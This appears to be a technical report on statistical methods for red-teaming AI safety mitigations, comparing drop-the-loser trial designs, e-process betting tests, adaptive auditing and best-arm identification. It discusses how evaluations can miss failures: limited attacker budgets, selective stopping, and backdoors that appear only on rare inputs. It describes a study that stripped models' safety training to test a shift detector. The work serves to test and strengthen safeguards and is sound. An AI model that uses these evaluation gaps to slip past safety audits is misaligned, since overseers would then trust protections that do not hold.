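Greenstreet and colleagues use the ordinary O'Brien-Fleming boundaries for a single candidate. These boundaries still keep the pairwise error rate at 2.5% or less, because dropping a mitigation only removes chances for a false positive.

Suppose mitigation A is no better than the current safeguard. If the red team kept A in the test regardless of the results, its statistic would cross a boundary at one of the three looks with probability 2.5%. Under the drop-the-loser rule, A can be falsely declared better only if it crosses one of those boundaries and has not already been eliminated. At the first look, the other remaining mitigation must also pass. Every false declaration of A under the rule would therefore also have occurred without it.

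When none of the three mitigations works, the pairwise rate is 1.9%. It comes close to 2.5% only if the other two are so bad that A always survives. Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a range of effect sizes, with a million trials for each combination, and the highest error rate was 2.496%. They accept this slight strictness because it lets a trial team remove another arm early, for example because of a safety concern, without recalculating the boundaries for A.

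### How many attempts the designs need

The main alternative is the multi-arm multi-stage design, which drops an arm when its statistic falls below a futility boundary, so the number of remaining arms isn't known in advance. Greenstreet and colleagues tried two such boundaries. The symmetric boundary mirrors the success boundary and drops an arm only if it does much worse than the control. The zero boundary drops any arm that isn't ahead of the control. In both versions, the trial stops as soon as one arm reaches the success boundary.

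The table gives the maximum and average number of attempts. "One works" means one mitigation has a rate of 7% and the other two have 11%.

| Design | Maximum | Average if none works | Average if one works | Average if all work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-the-loser with early stopping | 1,854 | 1,847 | 1,596 | 1,485 |
| Drop-the-loser without early stopping | 1,827 | 1,827 | 1,827 | 1,827 |
| Multi-arm multi-stage, symmetric futility | 2,352 | 2,332 | 1,833 | 1,591 |
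| Multi-arm multi-stage, zero futility | 2,436 | 1,609 | 1,603 | 1,592 |
| All arms to the end, one test | 2,276 | 2,276 | 2,276 | 2,276 |

Early stopping raises the maximum number of attempts by 27. It reduces the average number by 231 if one mitigation works, with a 62.5% chance of finishing early, and by 342 if all of them work, with an 83.7% chance. The lower maximum is a strong argument for dropping the loser when a red team has already paid for a fixed number of attacker-hours.

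When no mitigation works, the drop-the-loser design almost always runs to the end, while the multi-arm multi-stage design with a futility boundary of zero saves about 238 attempts on average by stopping early. A developer that expects most of its candidates to fail, and can use the leftover budget for something else, may prefer the multi-arm design. Wason and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a treatment must meet a minimum standard at each look. Like the non-binding futility rules in the FDA draft, this requirement can't raise the type I error rate if the critical value stays the same.

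### The design has less than 90% power

Greenstreet and colleagues chose 206 attempts per arm and round to give 90% power, but the variance approximation behind that figure is too optimistic for this example. They measure effects as log-odds ratios. If attacks succeed at rate $p$, the observed log-odds after $n$ attempts have a variance of about

$$\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The calculation uses $\sigma^2 = 9.47$ as the variance for one attempt in both arms of a comparison. This is the control's value, $1/(0.12 \times 0.88)$. For a mitigation with a rate of 7%, the variance is 15.4, because log-odds based on fewer successes are less precise.

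If the red team makes 618 attempts on each of two safeguards with rates of 12% and 7%, drops neither, and runs one ordinary test at the end, that test has only about 85% power with binomial variances. The full drop-the-loser design, which must also keep the good mitigation through two eliminations, has about 81% power. The same method gives 90% with the variance that Greenstreet and colleagues assumed (own calculations).

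For 90% power, the red team would need about 265 attempts per arm in each round, or roughly 2,400 in total. The totals for the other designs seem to come from the same approximation and are probably too low as well, so the ranking in the table should hold. The type I error rate isn't affected in the same way, because under the null hypothesis the mitigation and the control have the same rate. The only effect is that the developer is more likely than it thinks to miss a mitigation that works.

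### Pairwise and family-wise error in numbers

If none of the three mitigations works, the design without early stopping has a 1.8% chance of falsely declaring any given one of them better. Only one mitigation survives to be tested, so two false declarations can't happen in the same experiment, and the three chances add up:

$$3 \times 0.018 = 0.054.$$

The family-wise error rate is thus about 5.4%, more than twice the 2.5% the developer planned for. With early stopping, the rate is 1.9% per mitigation and about 5.7% in total, minus a tiny overlap from stops at the first look.

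Trial statisticians disagree about which type I error rate to control. In *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, Wason and Robertson (2020) describe opinions ranging from no correction to strict family-wise control, which regulators favour for confirmatory trials. Bratton, Parmar and colleagues (2016) write in *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* that the family-wise rate is often of greater interest when a study has several experimental arms.

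One motor neuron disease trial switched from controlling the family-wise error rate to the pairwise approach. Its *Statistical analysis plan for the motor neuron disease systematic multi-arm adaptive randomised trial* explains that early versions of the protocol allowed the switch if statisticians came to agree on the pairwise approach. Only information from outside the trial could prompt it. From 2021 the trial team judged that opinion had shifted that way, and stopped adjusting for multiple comparisons. They argued that comparing memantine with a placebo and comparing trazodone with a placebo answer separate questions.

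That argument is reasonable for two drugs, because a doctor who wants to know about memantine loses nothing if the trial was wrong about trazodone. The argument would also apply to a developer that tests a filter for one product and a training change for another, and publishes a separate claim about each.

Controlling the error rate separately for each mitigation doesn't suit a developer that will deploy whichever one survives, since a false declaration about any of the three has the same result. Such a developer could truthfully report a 2.5% error rate for each mitigation while having a 5.4% risk of making a false announcement.

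Wason and Robertson propose a compromise, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of recommendations that are false. It wouldn't make the test any easier to pass here, because a drop-the-loser test recommends at most one mitigation. The share of false recommendations is therefore either zero or one, and its expected value is the probability of a false recommendation.

### Repairing the family-wise rate

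The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of mitigations. Greenstreet and colleagues mention it as an option for their design but note that it is overly conservative. Testing each mitigation at 0.83% instead of 2.5% raises the O'Brien-Fleming boundaries to about 4.19, 2.96 and 2.42 (own calculation). Mitigation A, whose statistic was 2.49 after round two, would then need a third round. If the totals after that round were 74 and 43 successes, its statistic would be 3.01, which is above the final boundary of 2.42.

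The true family-wise error rate with these boundaries would be about 2%, so they are stricter than necessary. With 206 attempts per arm and round, power falls to about 70%. Restoring it to 90% takes about 322 attempts per arm and round, or 2,900 in total (own calculations), about 500 more than under pairwise control. The extra attempts seem worthwhile for a developer that will announce a single winner, especially if automated attackers make most of the attempts.

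Dunnett's correction is more exact because it takes account of the shared control, which gives any two mitigations' statistics a correlation of one half at the same look when the arms are equal in size. *A web application for the design of multi-arm clinical trials* defines the Dunnett threshold $z_D$ by

$$\alpha = 1 - P(Z_1 \le z_D, \dots, Z_K \le z_D),$$

with the probability calculated for correlated statistics and no real effects. For three mitigations and one look, this gives 2.35, while Bonferroni gives 2.39. In 2012, Magirr, Jaki and Whitehead extended Dunnett's method to several looks, with a success boundary and a futility boundary at each. Wason and colleagues report that the extension also has strong control. Their own value of 2.30 is slightly lower than Dunnett's 2.35 because a drop-the-loser test sometimes eliminates an arm that would have ended up with the highest statistic.

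### No lighter correction for the survivors

After a developer drops two of three mitigations, the final comparison still needs a critical value above 1.96. Using 1.96 would bring back the 5.4% error rate because the survivor was selected from three mitigations, and the red team would have tested either of the others instead if it had scored better by chance.

Hlavin, Hampson and Koenig (2017), in *Many-to-one comparisons after safety selection in multi-arm clinical trials*, study when a lighter correction is legitimate. In their main example, three treatments enter the trial and the investigators drop one because of side effects. The test statistic must reach 2.35 if they correct for all three comparisons, but only 2.21 if they correct for the remaining two. They show that using the lower threshold can push the error rate above the permitted level if the reason for dropping a treatment is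 linked to its measured benefit. Their extreme case is choosing the most promising treatment and then making no correction, as the developer with the 1.96 threshold does.

Dropping a mitigation because it is worse than the current safeguard raises the error rate less than dropping it because it came last. Suppose a red team tests two ineffective mitigations once, discards any that does worse than the current safeguard, and corrects only for those left. The family-wise error rate is then about 2.8%, above the 2.5% the developer promised (own calculation). The increase is small because a poor result often means that the current safeguard did well by chance, which also makes the other mitigation look worse.

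### Dropping a mitigation that refuses harmless requests

A mitigation can block attacks well and still be useless because it also makes the model refuse ordinary requests. A developer that discovers this after round one will want to drop the mitigation, however low its attack success rate.

Hlavin and colleagues analyse a similar case, with side effects in place of wrongful refusals. In their model, the lighter correction is safe if chance variations in side effects and benefit are unrelated, or if patients with worse side effects tend to benefit more. It fails if patients with fewer side effects tend to benefit more, because a treatment that passes the side-effect check by luck is then likely to look effective by luck too.

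Most red-teaming setups should be on the safe side of this line. A developer normally measures wrongful refusals on a separate set of harmless prompts, so chance errors in that measurement are unrelated to those in the attack results. A technical fault that made the model refuse everything would also cause no problem here, because it would make the mitigation look worse on harmless prompts and better against attacks. Grading is more likely to cause trouble. If each mitigation has its own human grader, a lenient one could overlook both wrongful refusals and successful attacks, making the mitigation look better than it is on both measures. Giving every grader a random share of each mitigation's results would largely prevent this.

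### Other departures from the plan

According to Wason and colleagues, dropping more arms than planned lowers the family-wise error rate, while keeping more raises it. A developer could easily want to keep more arms than planned in red-teaming. Suppose that after round two, 29 attacks have succeeded against A and 30 against B. Dropping B because of one attack seems arbitrary, so the developer would like to keep both. The developer would then have two chances to make a false declaration in the final round, and the critical value of 2.30 would be too low to hold the error rate at its planned level.

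For tests without early stopping, a developer that expects such temptations can use Dunnett's 2.35 for the final comparison. That threshold covers all three mitigations even if they all reach the last round, so the error rate stays within 2.5% no matter which ones the developer drops or why. This flexibility requires almost no extra evidence. If 74 attacks succeed against the current safeguard, a mitigation can let through at most 49 under either threshold (own calculation).

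Changing the rules midway through a test with early stopping requires a more complex analysis. *Adaptive multiarm multistage clinical trials* describes an approach based on closed testing. To declare A effective, the analyst must reject the hypothesis that A doesn't work and every joint hypothesis that includes it: that neither A nor B works, that neither A nor C works, and that none of the three works. For each hypothesis, the analyst calculates a separate p-value from the new data in each stage and corrects it for the number of mitigations in the hypothesis.

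None of these methods covers a mitigation that the developer modifies between rounds, because the earlier and later results would then come from different mitigations.

### Waiting for verdicts

All these sample sizes assume that the red team knows the results of each round before it starts the next. Wason and colleagues examine the effect of delayed results, using a trial of four treatments that measures each patient's outcome 24 weeks after they join. With immediate results, a two-stage design needs 14% fewer patients than a trial with no interim analysis. With the delay, the reduction is 7% when two patients join per week, and it disappears when four do. The reduction shrinks because, by the time the results arrive, the trial has already enrolled many patients on treatments it is about to drop.

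A red team faces the same problem if attackers produce transcripts faster than experts can judge them. It can pause between rounds or rank the mitigations on a quicker measure. Bratton and colleagues describe trials that drop arms on an intermediate outcome, which is available before the definitive one. *Assessing the impact of efficacy stopping rules on the error rates* (Blenkinsop, Parmar and Choodari-Oskooei, 2019) examines an extension that also allows trials to declare success early, but only on the definitive outcome. A red team could similarly use an automated judge to decide which mitigation to drop and experts' verdicts to declare success. A poor automated judge would make the team more likely to discard the best mitigation, but it wouldn't raise the pairwise error rate, since a mitigation would still have to cross its boundary on the experts' verdicts.

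### Discarding a good mitigation

The rule removes a mitigation after each of the first two looks even if all three are excellent. Greenstreet and colleagues warn that when every treatment works, the trial will probably drop an effective one before it reaches a boundary, and they recommend considering a multi-arm multi-stage design if the aim is to find all the effective treatments. This matters more for a developer that can deploy several mitigations together. A second-place classifier might catch attacks that the winner misses, and ranking mitigations by their separate attack success rates doesn't show whether it does.

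If only one mitigation is good, the rule seldom drops it. With rates of 7%, 11% and 11%, the red team would drop the best mitigation about 2% of the time at the first look and about 3% at the second (own calculation). Mistakes are much more likely when the rates are close. After one round, a mitigation with a true rate of 7% would rank below one with a rate of 8% about 35% of the time, counting half of all ties (own calculation). Dropping the better of those two would reduce protection by one percentage point, which may not matter much. It would be a more serious mistake to conclude that the dropped mitigation had failed and abandon work on it, because coming last after 206 attempts is only weak evidence of failure.

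## The view that evidence should stay valid whenever testing stops

Planned boundaries control the error rate only if the results do not influence when the developer looks at them. Red teams seldom meet this condition. Attackers pursue promising tricks, teams switch to another mitigation after a day without a successful attack, and managers ask whether testing can stop after a long run of blocked attacks. Critics of planned designs therefore want statistics whose validity doesn't depend on a schedule.

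Scientists often fail to settle when they will stop collecting data before they see results. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. The team behind a famous study on "power posing" ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checked the effect along the way, its lead author later said. At the time, this had seemed like a way to save money. AI testers have even more freedom. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 test cases, and choose both the cases and the stopping point as results come in.

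The proposed remedy is the e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most one no matter when testing stops.

### Testing by betting

An e-process is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth. The gambler doubts that attacks succeed at least 12% of the time, and starts with a stake of 1. Before each attack, the gambler bets the whole stake on the outcome, at odds that would be fair if the success rate were exactly 12%. If the gambler believes the true rate is 7%, a blocked attack multiplies the stake by 0.93/0.88, or about 1.057, and a successful attack multiplies it by 0.07/0.12, or about 0.583. With $x_i = 1$ for a successful attack and 0 for a blocked one, the wealth after $t$ attempts is

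$$E_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(\frac{0.07}{0.12}\right)^{x_i}\left(\frac{0.93}{0.88}\right)^{1-x_i}.$$

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the expected multiplier is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{0.93}{0.88} + p\,\frac{0.07}{0.12}.$$

This equals 1 when $p$ is 12% and is lower when $p$ is higher. So if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and a large fortune is evidence against it.

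Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, says how large the fortune must be:

$$P\left(E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha.$$

Let $r$ be the probability, under the null, that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 40, at which point the gambler stops. The expected final wealth is at least $40r$, since wealth is never negative. It also can't exceed 1, because none of the bets was favourable. So $r$ is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. A developer can therefore check the wealth after every attack and declare that the rate is below 12% as soon as the wealth reaches 40.

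If every attack is blocked from the start, the gambler's wealth reaches 40 after 67 attempts. Each successful attack wipes out the gains from about ten blocked ones. If the true attack success rate is 7%, reaching 40 takes roughly 270 attempts on average, and about half of such tests get there within 220 (own calculations).

In the first round of the running example, mitigation A let through 13 of 206 attacks, which brings its evidence to 38.8 (own calculation). Under a planned design, the red team would have to complete another round before the next look. With an e-process and a threshold of 40, one more blocked attack is enough to reach the threshold. The same rule would solve the problem of the final near miss, because a developer with evidence of 30 can order another 200 attempts and keep multiplying the new results into the evidence.

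### What the null hypothesis has to say about each attempt

The argument for Ville's inequality requires only that, if the null is true, the next attack has at least a 12% chance of success whatever has happened so far. The attempts need not be independent or equally difficult, so attackers may copy what worked an hour ago or switch to a new language after ten failures. Ramdas and colleagues likewise allow observations that are neither independent nor identically distributed.

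This bound on each attempt is still an assumption, and it limits what a rejection means. If the chance of success varies between attacks, a rejection refutes only the claim that every attack had at least a 12% chance. A red-teamer who tires and sends weaker attacks can therefore increase the evidence even if the mitigation has not improved.

The developer must also fix each bet before seeing the outcome and count every attempt from the start of the test. Abandoning a bad run and starting again from 1 gives the mitigation a second chance to reach 40, so the error rate can nearly double. The developer may stop at any time but may not change the system during the test. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with e-processes, has evaluators fix the model before they draw the test questions. If a developer patches a mitigation halfway through, evidence about the new version has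 to start again from 1.

The gambler's guess of 7% affects how long the test takes, but not its error rate. If the true rate were 9%, the average length of the test would rise to about 2,070 attempts. At 9.3% or more, the gambler's wealth would tend to shrink even if the true rate were still below 12% (own calculations). A gambler who is unsure can split the initial stake among several guesses, which Ramdas and colleagues call the method of mixtures, or update the guess based on earlier attempts.

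### Several mitigations

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) gives each candidate setting of a model its own e-process, which tests the null hypothesis that the setting's risk exceeds a threshold. A red team can do the same for three mitigations. With the Bonferroni correction, each e-process must reach 3/0.025, or 120, to reject its null, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 2.5%. Reaching 120 takes 87 blocked attempts in a row, or an average of about 350 attempts if the true attack success rate is 7% (own calculations).

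| Mitigation | Round one: successes in 206 | Evidence | Round two: successes in 412 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 38.8 | 29 | 253 |
| B | 18 | 2.0 | 38 | 1.2 |
| C | 22 | 0.2 | dropped | – |

The figures for evidence are own calculations. A passes 120 by the end of round two.

The red team can drop C here for any reason, or bring it back next week, because pausing or dropping a mitigation only removes chances for a false declaration. The developer could also keep both A and B if their results are close. Being free to change which mitigations to drop is probably the best reason to use e-processes in this setting.

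### Absolute and relative claims

The test checks only whether a mitigation's attack success rate is below 12%, without comparing it to the current safeguard. If the current safeguard would have let through only 8% of the same attacks, a mitigation could pass and still be worse. Stricter thresholds also make the test much longer. To reject a rate of at least 1% in favour of 0.5%, the mitigation must block 733 attacks in a row (own calculation).

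Paired attacks can support a claim about how the candidate safeguard compares with the current one. The red team launches the same attack at both and ignores pairs in which both block it or both let it through. A pair is a win for the candidate if only the current safeguard fails, and a loss if only the candidate fails. If the candidate is no better, the chance of a win in each counted pair is at most one half, given everything that came before.

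*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies this betting test to AI agents that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. The test multiplies the evidence by 1.5 for a win and by 0.5 for a loss, and accepts the new version once the evidence reaches 20, for an error rate of 5%. Small language models tried to improve their own prompts for school mathematics. In one experiment, a single real improvement was available among many useless edits. Keeping every edit that raised the score led to about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of these turned out not to be improvements when checked on a larger set of problems. The betting test accepted only the real improvement. A paired test with a fixed sample did equally well, so most of the benefit came from using a proper test at all. The guarantee covers only the error rate of each pairwise comparison.

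Pairing saves the most testing when the same attacks tend to beat both safeguards. Suppose attacks succeed 12% of the time against the current safeguard and 7% against the candidate, and every attack that beats the candidate also beats the current safeguard. All the informative pairs are then wins for the candidate, and ten wins, or about 200 pairs, are enough to reach a threshold of 40. If success against one safeguard is independent of success against the other, the same bets take around 1,500 pairs. Smaller bets would reduce this to a little over 500 (own calculations).

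The attacks must not favour either safeguard. A prompt that an attacker has spent an hour tuning against the current safeguard will do worse against the candidate, so the candidate's chance of winning will exceed one half even if the two are equally good. A red team could toss a coin before each pair to decide which safeguard the attacker tunes the prompt against.

### An auditor who learns during the test

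A declaration after 67 straight blocks gives attackers almost no time to learn how a mitigation behaves, which is a serious weakness. Zhou and colleagues build the learning period into the test. In their setting, an auditor checks an AI system's answers for a failure mode, a kind of input on which the system performs badly. These inputs form a subgroup $S$, which must make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of all inputs and have an average score $V(S)$ below a threshold $q$.

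They test two null hypotheses at once. The model's null is that no failure mode exists:

$$H_0^{\text{mod}}: V(S) \ge q \text{ for every subgroup } S \text{ with share at least } \epsilon.$$

The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will work. By some point $\tau$ within a budget of $m$ observations, the auditor will be choosing subgroups $S_t$ that fail, and will continue to do so:

$$H_0^{\text{aud}}: \text{there is a } \tau \le m \text{ such that } V(S_t) < q \text{ for all } t \ge \tau.$$

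Rejecting the model's null means the auditor has found a failure mode. Rejecting the auditor's null means the system has passed this audit, which is the result closest to a declaration of safety.

The evidence against the model's null can grow from the first observation. The simplest version multiplies likelihood ratios, as in the running example, using a fixed guess about how badly the failing subgroup performs. A second version estimates that performance from the results. Two more versions also divide the initial stake among all the moments when the auditor might first find a failure, so that a slow start doesn't ruin the test. A developer can't just start over after a bad run, but dividing the stake in advance is a legitimate way to get a fresh start.

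The auditor's null is harder to test. Zhou and colleagues prove that before observation $m$, an anytime-valid test can't reject a false null more often than it is allowed to reject a true one. Suppose a test with a 40-observation budget often returned a pass at observation 30 for an auditor who was never going to find a failure mode. A second auditor might make identical choices up to observation 30 and then find a failure mode at observation 35. The data at observation 30 would be the same, so the test would return a pass just as often, but the pass would be wrong. Keeping the rate of wrong passes below 5% therefore keeps the rate of correct passes at observation 30 below 5% too.

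Their test therefore counts evidence only from $m$ onward. If a red team had 206 attempts to explore a mitigation, the evidence would start at 1 after those attempts. At a true rate of 7%, the mitigation would need roughly 270 more attempts to pass, or about 476 in all (own calculation). The ordinary version of the running example corresponds to an audit with no exploration budget.

A system either has a failure mode or doesn't, so the two nulls can't both be true. The auditor can therefore watch both e-processes and stop when either reaches $1/\alpha$, without correcting for running two tests.

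#### The two experiments

In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated whether an AI system answered each correctly. The threshold was 85% accuracy. The system had either no weakness, with accuracies of 92–96%, or a weakness in chemistry of one of three sizes, with accuracies of 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%. Within each of these three ranges, accuracy depended on the level of the question. Each audit had an exploration budget of 40 questions and a limit of 250, and they ran every setting 100 times at an error rate of 5%.

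The adaptive auditor was a set of small neural networks that retrained after each answer and picked questions the system seemed likely to get wrong. It found failure modes much more often than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance. Among the four e-processes, the one that learned its guess and allowed for a late start had the highest power. An auditor who already knew about the chemistry problem needed as few as 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failure mode in the sound system. Budgets of 10 and 70 gave similar results.

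The second experiment audited a real language-model pipeline that extracted social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from hospital notes. Human experts had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, for 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline agreed with them 88% of the time, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% by category, and 11 categories were below the threshold of 83%. Over 40 runs of up to 400 comparisons each, the adaptive auditor came to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled. The e-process that performed best in the first experiment again had the highest power, apart from an auditor that was given the categories to target in advance.

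#### Why a pass depends on the auditor

In the first experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. The null hypothesis was that this particular auditor would find the problem. That hypothesis was false, so rejecting it was not a statistical error. The system without a failure mode took substantially longer to pass when the auditor was adaptive, because a good auditor keeps finding the system's worst answers.

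Zhou and colleagues show that a pass implies robustness only if the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failing subgroup whenever one exists. Under this condition, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows. The condition is strong, but an automated auditor that samples widely from a fixed collection of questions can meet it, at least in theory. It is much harder to argue that a red team does, since there is no list of all possible jailbreaks to sample from. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related problem for auditors who write their own test cases: a pass then applies to the kinds of cases the auditor tends to produce.

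Even a strong auditor has a finite budget, so a developer that reports a pass should also report who the attackers were and how long they had to explore. A pass against novices limited to 40 attempts is very weak evidence of safety.

### Paying for the choice of leader

Separate e-processes for each mitigation do not account for which one is ahead. In *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity*, de la Peña, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead follow the current leader in trials that compare several doses of a drug with a control. They ask whether the best dose beats the control by more than a set margin.

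The difficulty is that the leader's total rises faster than any one dose's total would. Suppose two mitigations have blocked equally many attacks and each blocks 88% of them. On the next attack, the leading total goes up if either blocks it, which has a probability of $1 - 0.12^2$, or 98.6%. The extra 10.6 percentage points come purely from the option to switch leaders. For $r$ tied leaders that each succeed with probability $\theta$, this advantage is

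$$1-(1-\theta)^r-\theta.$$

De la Peña and colleagues subtract what they call the selection charge from the evidence at every update. Because the true $\theta$ is unknown, they use the value that makes the charge largest. The charge is zero when there is a single leader, so it stops accumulating once one arm takes the lead permanently.

A trial may declare success if the best observed difference is still at least the required effect after subtracting an average correction for selection and a margin for continuous monitoring. In a worked example with six doses, the required effect is 5 percentage points. After 216 patients per arm, the leading dose is 23.15 points better than the control. Subtracting 4.64 points for selection and 13.32 for monitoring leaves 5.19, slightly more than the required 5.

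In another set of simulated trials, the analyst ignored the planned schedule. All six doses were exactly at the required margin, so any declaration was false. The permitted error rate was 5%, and each of the 60,000 trials had at most 500 patients per arm.

| Rule | When the analyst checks | False declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary for five looks | At the five planned looks | 4.53% |
| Boundary for five looks | Every 10 patients per arm, from 100 | 7.77% |
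| Boundary for five looks | After every update, from 100 | 9.39% |
| Boundary for one final look | At the end | 4.78% |
| Boundary for one final look | After every update, from 100 | 24.27% |
| Leader's e-process with selection charge | After every update | 1.35% |
| Same e-process without the charge | After every update | 7.26% |
| Separate e-processes with Bonferroni | After every update | 0.80% |

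Reusing the five-look boundary at every update roughly doubles the error rate, which is serious but far smaller than the increase from reusing a one-look boundary. The last row of the table is awkward for de la Peña and colleagues because the separate e-processes produce fewer false declarations and, as they report, have higher power when the effect is moderate or strong.

Their method is less suitable for the running example. It assumes one new result from every arm at each update, and they say that dropping arms would require an extension. It also shows only that some dose works, not that the leading dose does. It allows for the largest variance that yes-or-no outcomes can have, which is about three times the variance at attack success rates of 12% and 7%. Even without a correction for selection, a five-point lead over the current safeguard would pass at the 5% level only after about 1,500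 attempts per arm (own calculation).

### Testing changes to a safeguard

Developers may need to retest a mitigation whenever they update the underlying model. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to detect whether a model has changed by more than a chosen tolerance. The original and updated models answer the same prompts, a scoring program rates the answers, and a neural network learns to bet on differences between the ratings.

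Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models by training them further, and saved ten altered versions of each. When set to tolerate no change, the test used toxicity scores to detect almost 80% of even the least altered versions of one model, Llama 3, within 2,000 samples. It needed only hundreds of samples to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, it raised a false alarm less than 5% of the time. They warn that the test isn't designed to catch isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only on rare inputs. This is a large gap for testing a safeguard, because a new jailbreak may work only on rare inputs too. The absence of an alarm also doesn't prove that the safeguard still works, because the null hypothesis is that nothing important has changed.

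*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) treats "no important change" as a conclusion that needs its own evidence. Its method, SOLD, classifies an update as improving accuracy, worsening it or leaving it within a tolerance. SOLD runs four betting tests, two for each edge of the tolerance range. At most two of the four null hypotheses can be both true and lead to a wrong decision if rejected, so a threshold of $2/\alpha$ keeps the probability of such an error within $\alpha$.

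SOLD also reduces the work for human graders. A language model predicts the verdict on each response, and SOLD uses these predictions to choose which responses people check. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, random checking without the predictions took 5.4 times as many human labels on average. SOLD made no wrong decision in any run on real data. A red team could use it on a fixed collection of old attacks to test whether an update has weakened a mitigation against them. Its results don't cover new kinds of attack, because it samples only from a pool that exists before the test.

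### The reply from planned designs

Defenders of planned looks point out that continuous monitoring reduces statistical power, and that a developer who could have kept to a schedule loses that power for no benefit. The next table gives De la Peña and colleagues' own figures for how often each method correctly declared success within 500 patients per arm, and how many patients per arm it used on average.

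| Method | Best dose 10 points above control | Best dose 15 points above | Best dose 20 points above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five planned looks | 29.3%; 444 | 84.4%; 308 | 99.6%; 190 |
| Leader's e-process | 11.5%; 473 | 57.1%; 370 | 94.8%; 223 |
| Separate e-processes | 10.0%; 479 | 60.3%; 370 | 97.0%; 218 |

In the middle case, the planned design succeeds far more often and uses about 60 fewer patients per arm. The gap is partly because these particular e-processes are conservative, with false declaration rates around 1% when 5% is allowed.

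The likelihood ratio in the running example is more efficient because the 7% guess it uses is exactly right, but it still has less power than a planned test when the number of attempts is limited. A single planned test of the 12% threshold has 90% power with about 370 attempts, by which point the e-process has reached 40 in roughly 80% of tests. If success against one safeguard is unrelated to success against the other, paired betting on the relative claim has roughly 70% power after 618 pairs, even with the best bet size, compared with 85% for an ordinary test (own calculations).

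Planned designs are less rigid than their critics suggest, because spending functions allow the timing of interim looks to change. A developer could also have someone outside the red team hold the results until each planned look, so that nobody stops testing because of a lucky streak. But attackers could still learn from their own successes, and that learning would undermine the independence that planned boundaries rely on.

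The better method therefore depends largely on how the attacks are generated. With an automated attacker that draws from a fixed set of prompts, a schedule is easy to keep, and the planned design makes better use of the same budget. Human experts who pursue whatever works won't follow the schedule, so the planned design's power figures don't apply, but the e-process at least keeps its error guarantee.

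A developer that can't predict which situation it will face could split the permitted error between the two methods, with 1.25% for planned looks and 1.25% for an e-process with a threshold of 80. At a true rate of 7%, this e-process would take about 320 attempts on average instead of 270 (own calculation). If the schedule broke down, the developer would discard the planned test and rely on the e-process alone. It would have to commit to both thresholds before the first attack, because choosing the more favourable method afterwards would inflate the error rate again.

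## The view that choosing and certifying should be separate steps

A third option, besides planned boundaries and e-processes, is to choose a mitigation and certify it in separate steps. The developer searches for the best mitigation by any method, freezes the winner, and tests it once against the current safeguard on attacks not used in the search. The other two options use the same attacks to choose a mitigation and to show that it works, so the developer has to fix the rules before the first attack.

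The error rate of this arrangement is easy to bound. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the search ends with mitigation $k$. If the fresh results are independent of the search, the probability of a false declaration is

$$\sum_{k:\,H_k \text{ true}} q_k \, P(\text{fresh test rejects } H_k) \;\le\; 0.025 \sum_k q_k \;\le\; 0.025.$$

Separating choosing from certifying controls the family-wise error rate without correcting for the number of candidates or looks. During the search, the developer can check results every hour, keep two mitigations that are nearly tied, or patch one between rounds, which no drop-the-loser method allows.

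*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) and *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) both argue for efficient searches, though among AI models rather than mitigations. Neither proposes a fresh test of the winner. Combining such a search with a certification round for safety mitigations is this report's own synthesis, as are the cost figures below.

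### Finding the best arm

Statisticians call the search problem best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine whose arms pay out at different unknown rates. In red-teaming each mitigation is an arm, an attack on it is a pull, and a blocked attack is a payout. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, define the goal as choosing an arm $\hat{i}$ such that

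$$P(\hat{i} \ne i^*) \le \delta,$$

where $i^*$ is the truly best arm and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong choice. In this fixed-confidence version, the number of pulls depends on how hard the arms are to tell apart. In the fixed-budget version, the number of pulls is set and the confidence varies.

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, give a method called successive elimination. For $n$ mitigations it works like this:

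1. Attack every remaining mitigation once more, and update the share of attacks that each has blocked.
2. After $t$ attacks on each, calculate the margin $\alpha_t = \sqrt{\ln(cnt^2/\delta)/t}$, where $c$ is a constant above 4.
3. Drop every mitigation whose share is at least $2\alpha_t$ below the leader's.
4. Repeat until one mitigation is left.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every observed share stays within $\alpha_t$ of its true value throughout the search. In that case, the best mitigation never falls far enough behind to be dropped. Since $\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero, the search eventually drops all the worse ones.

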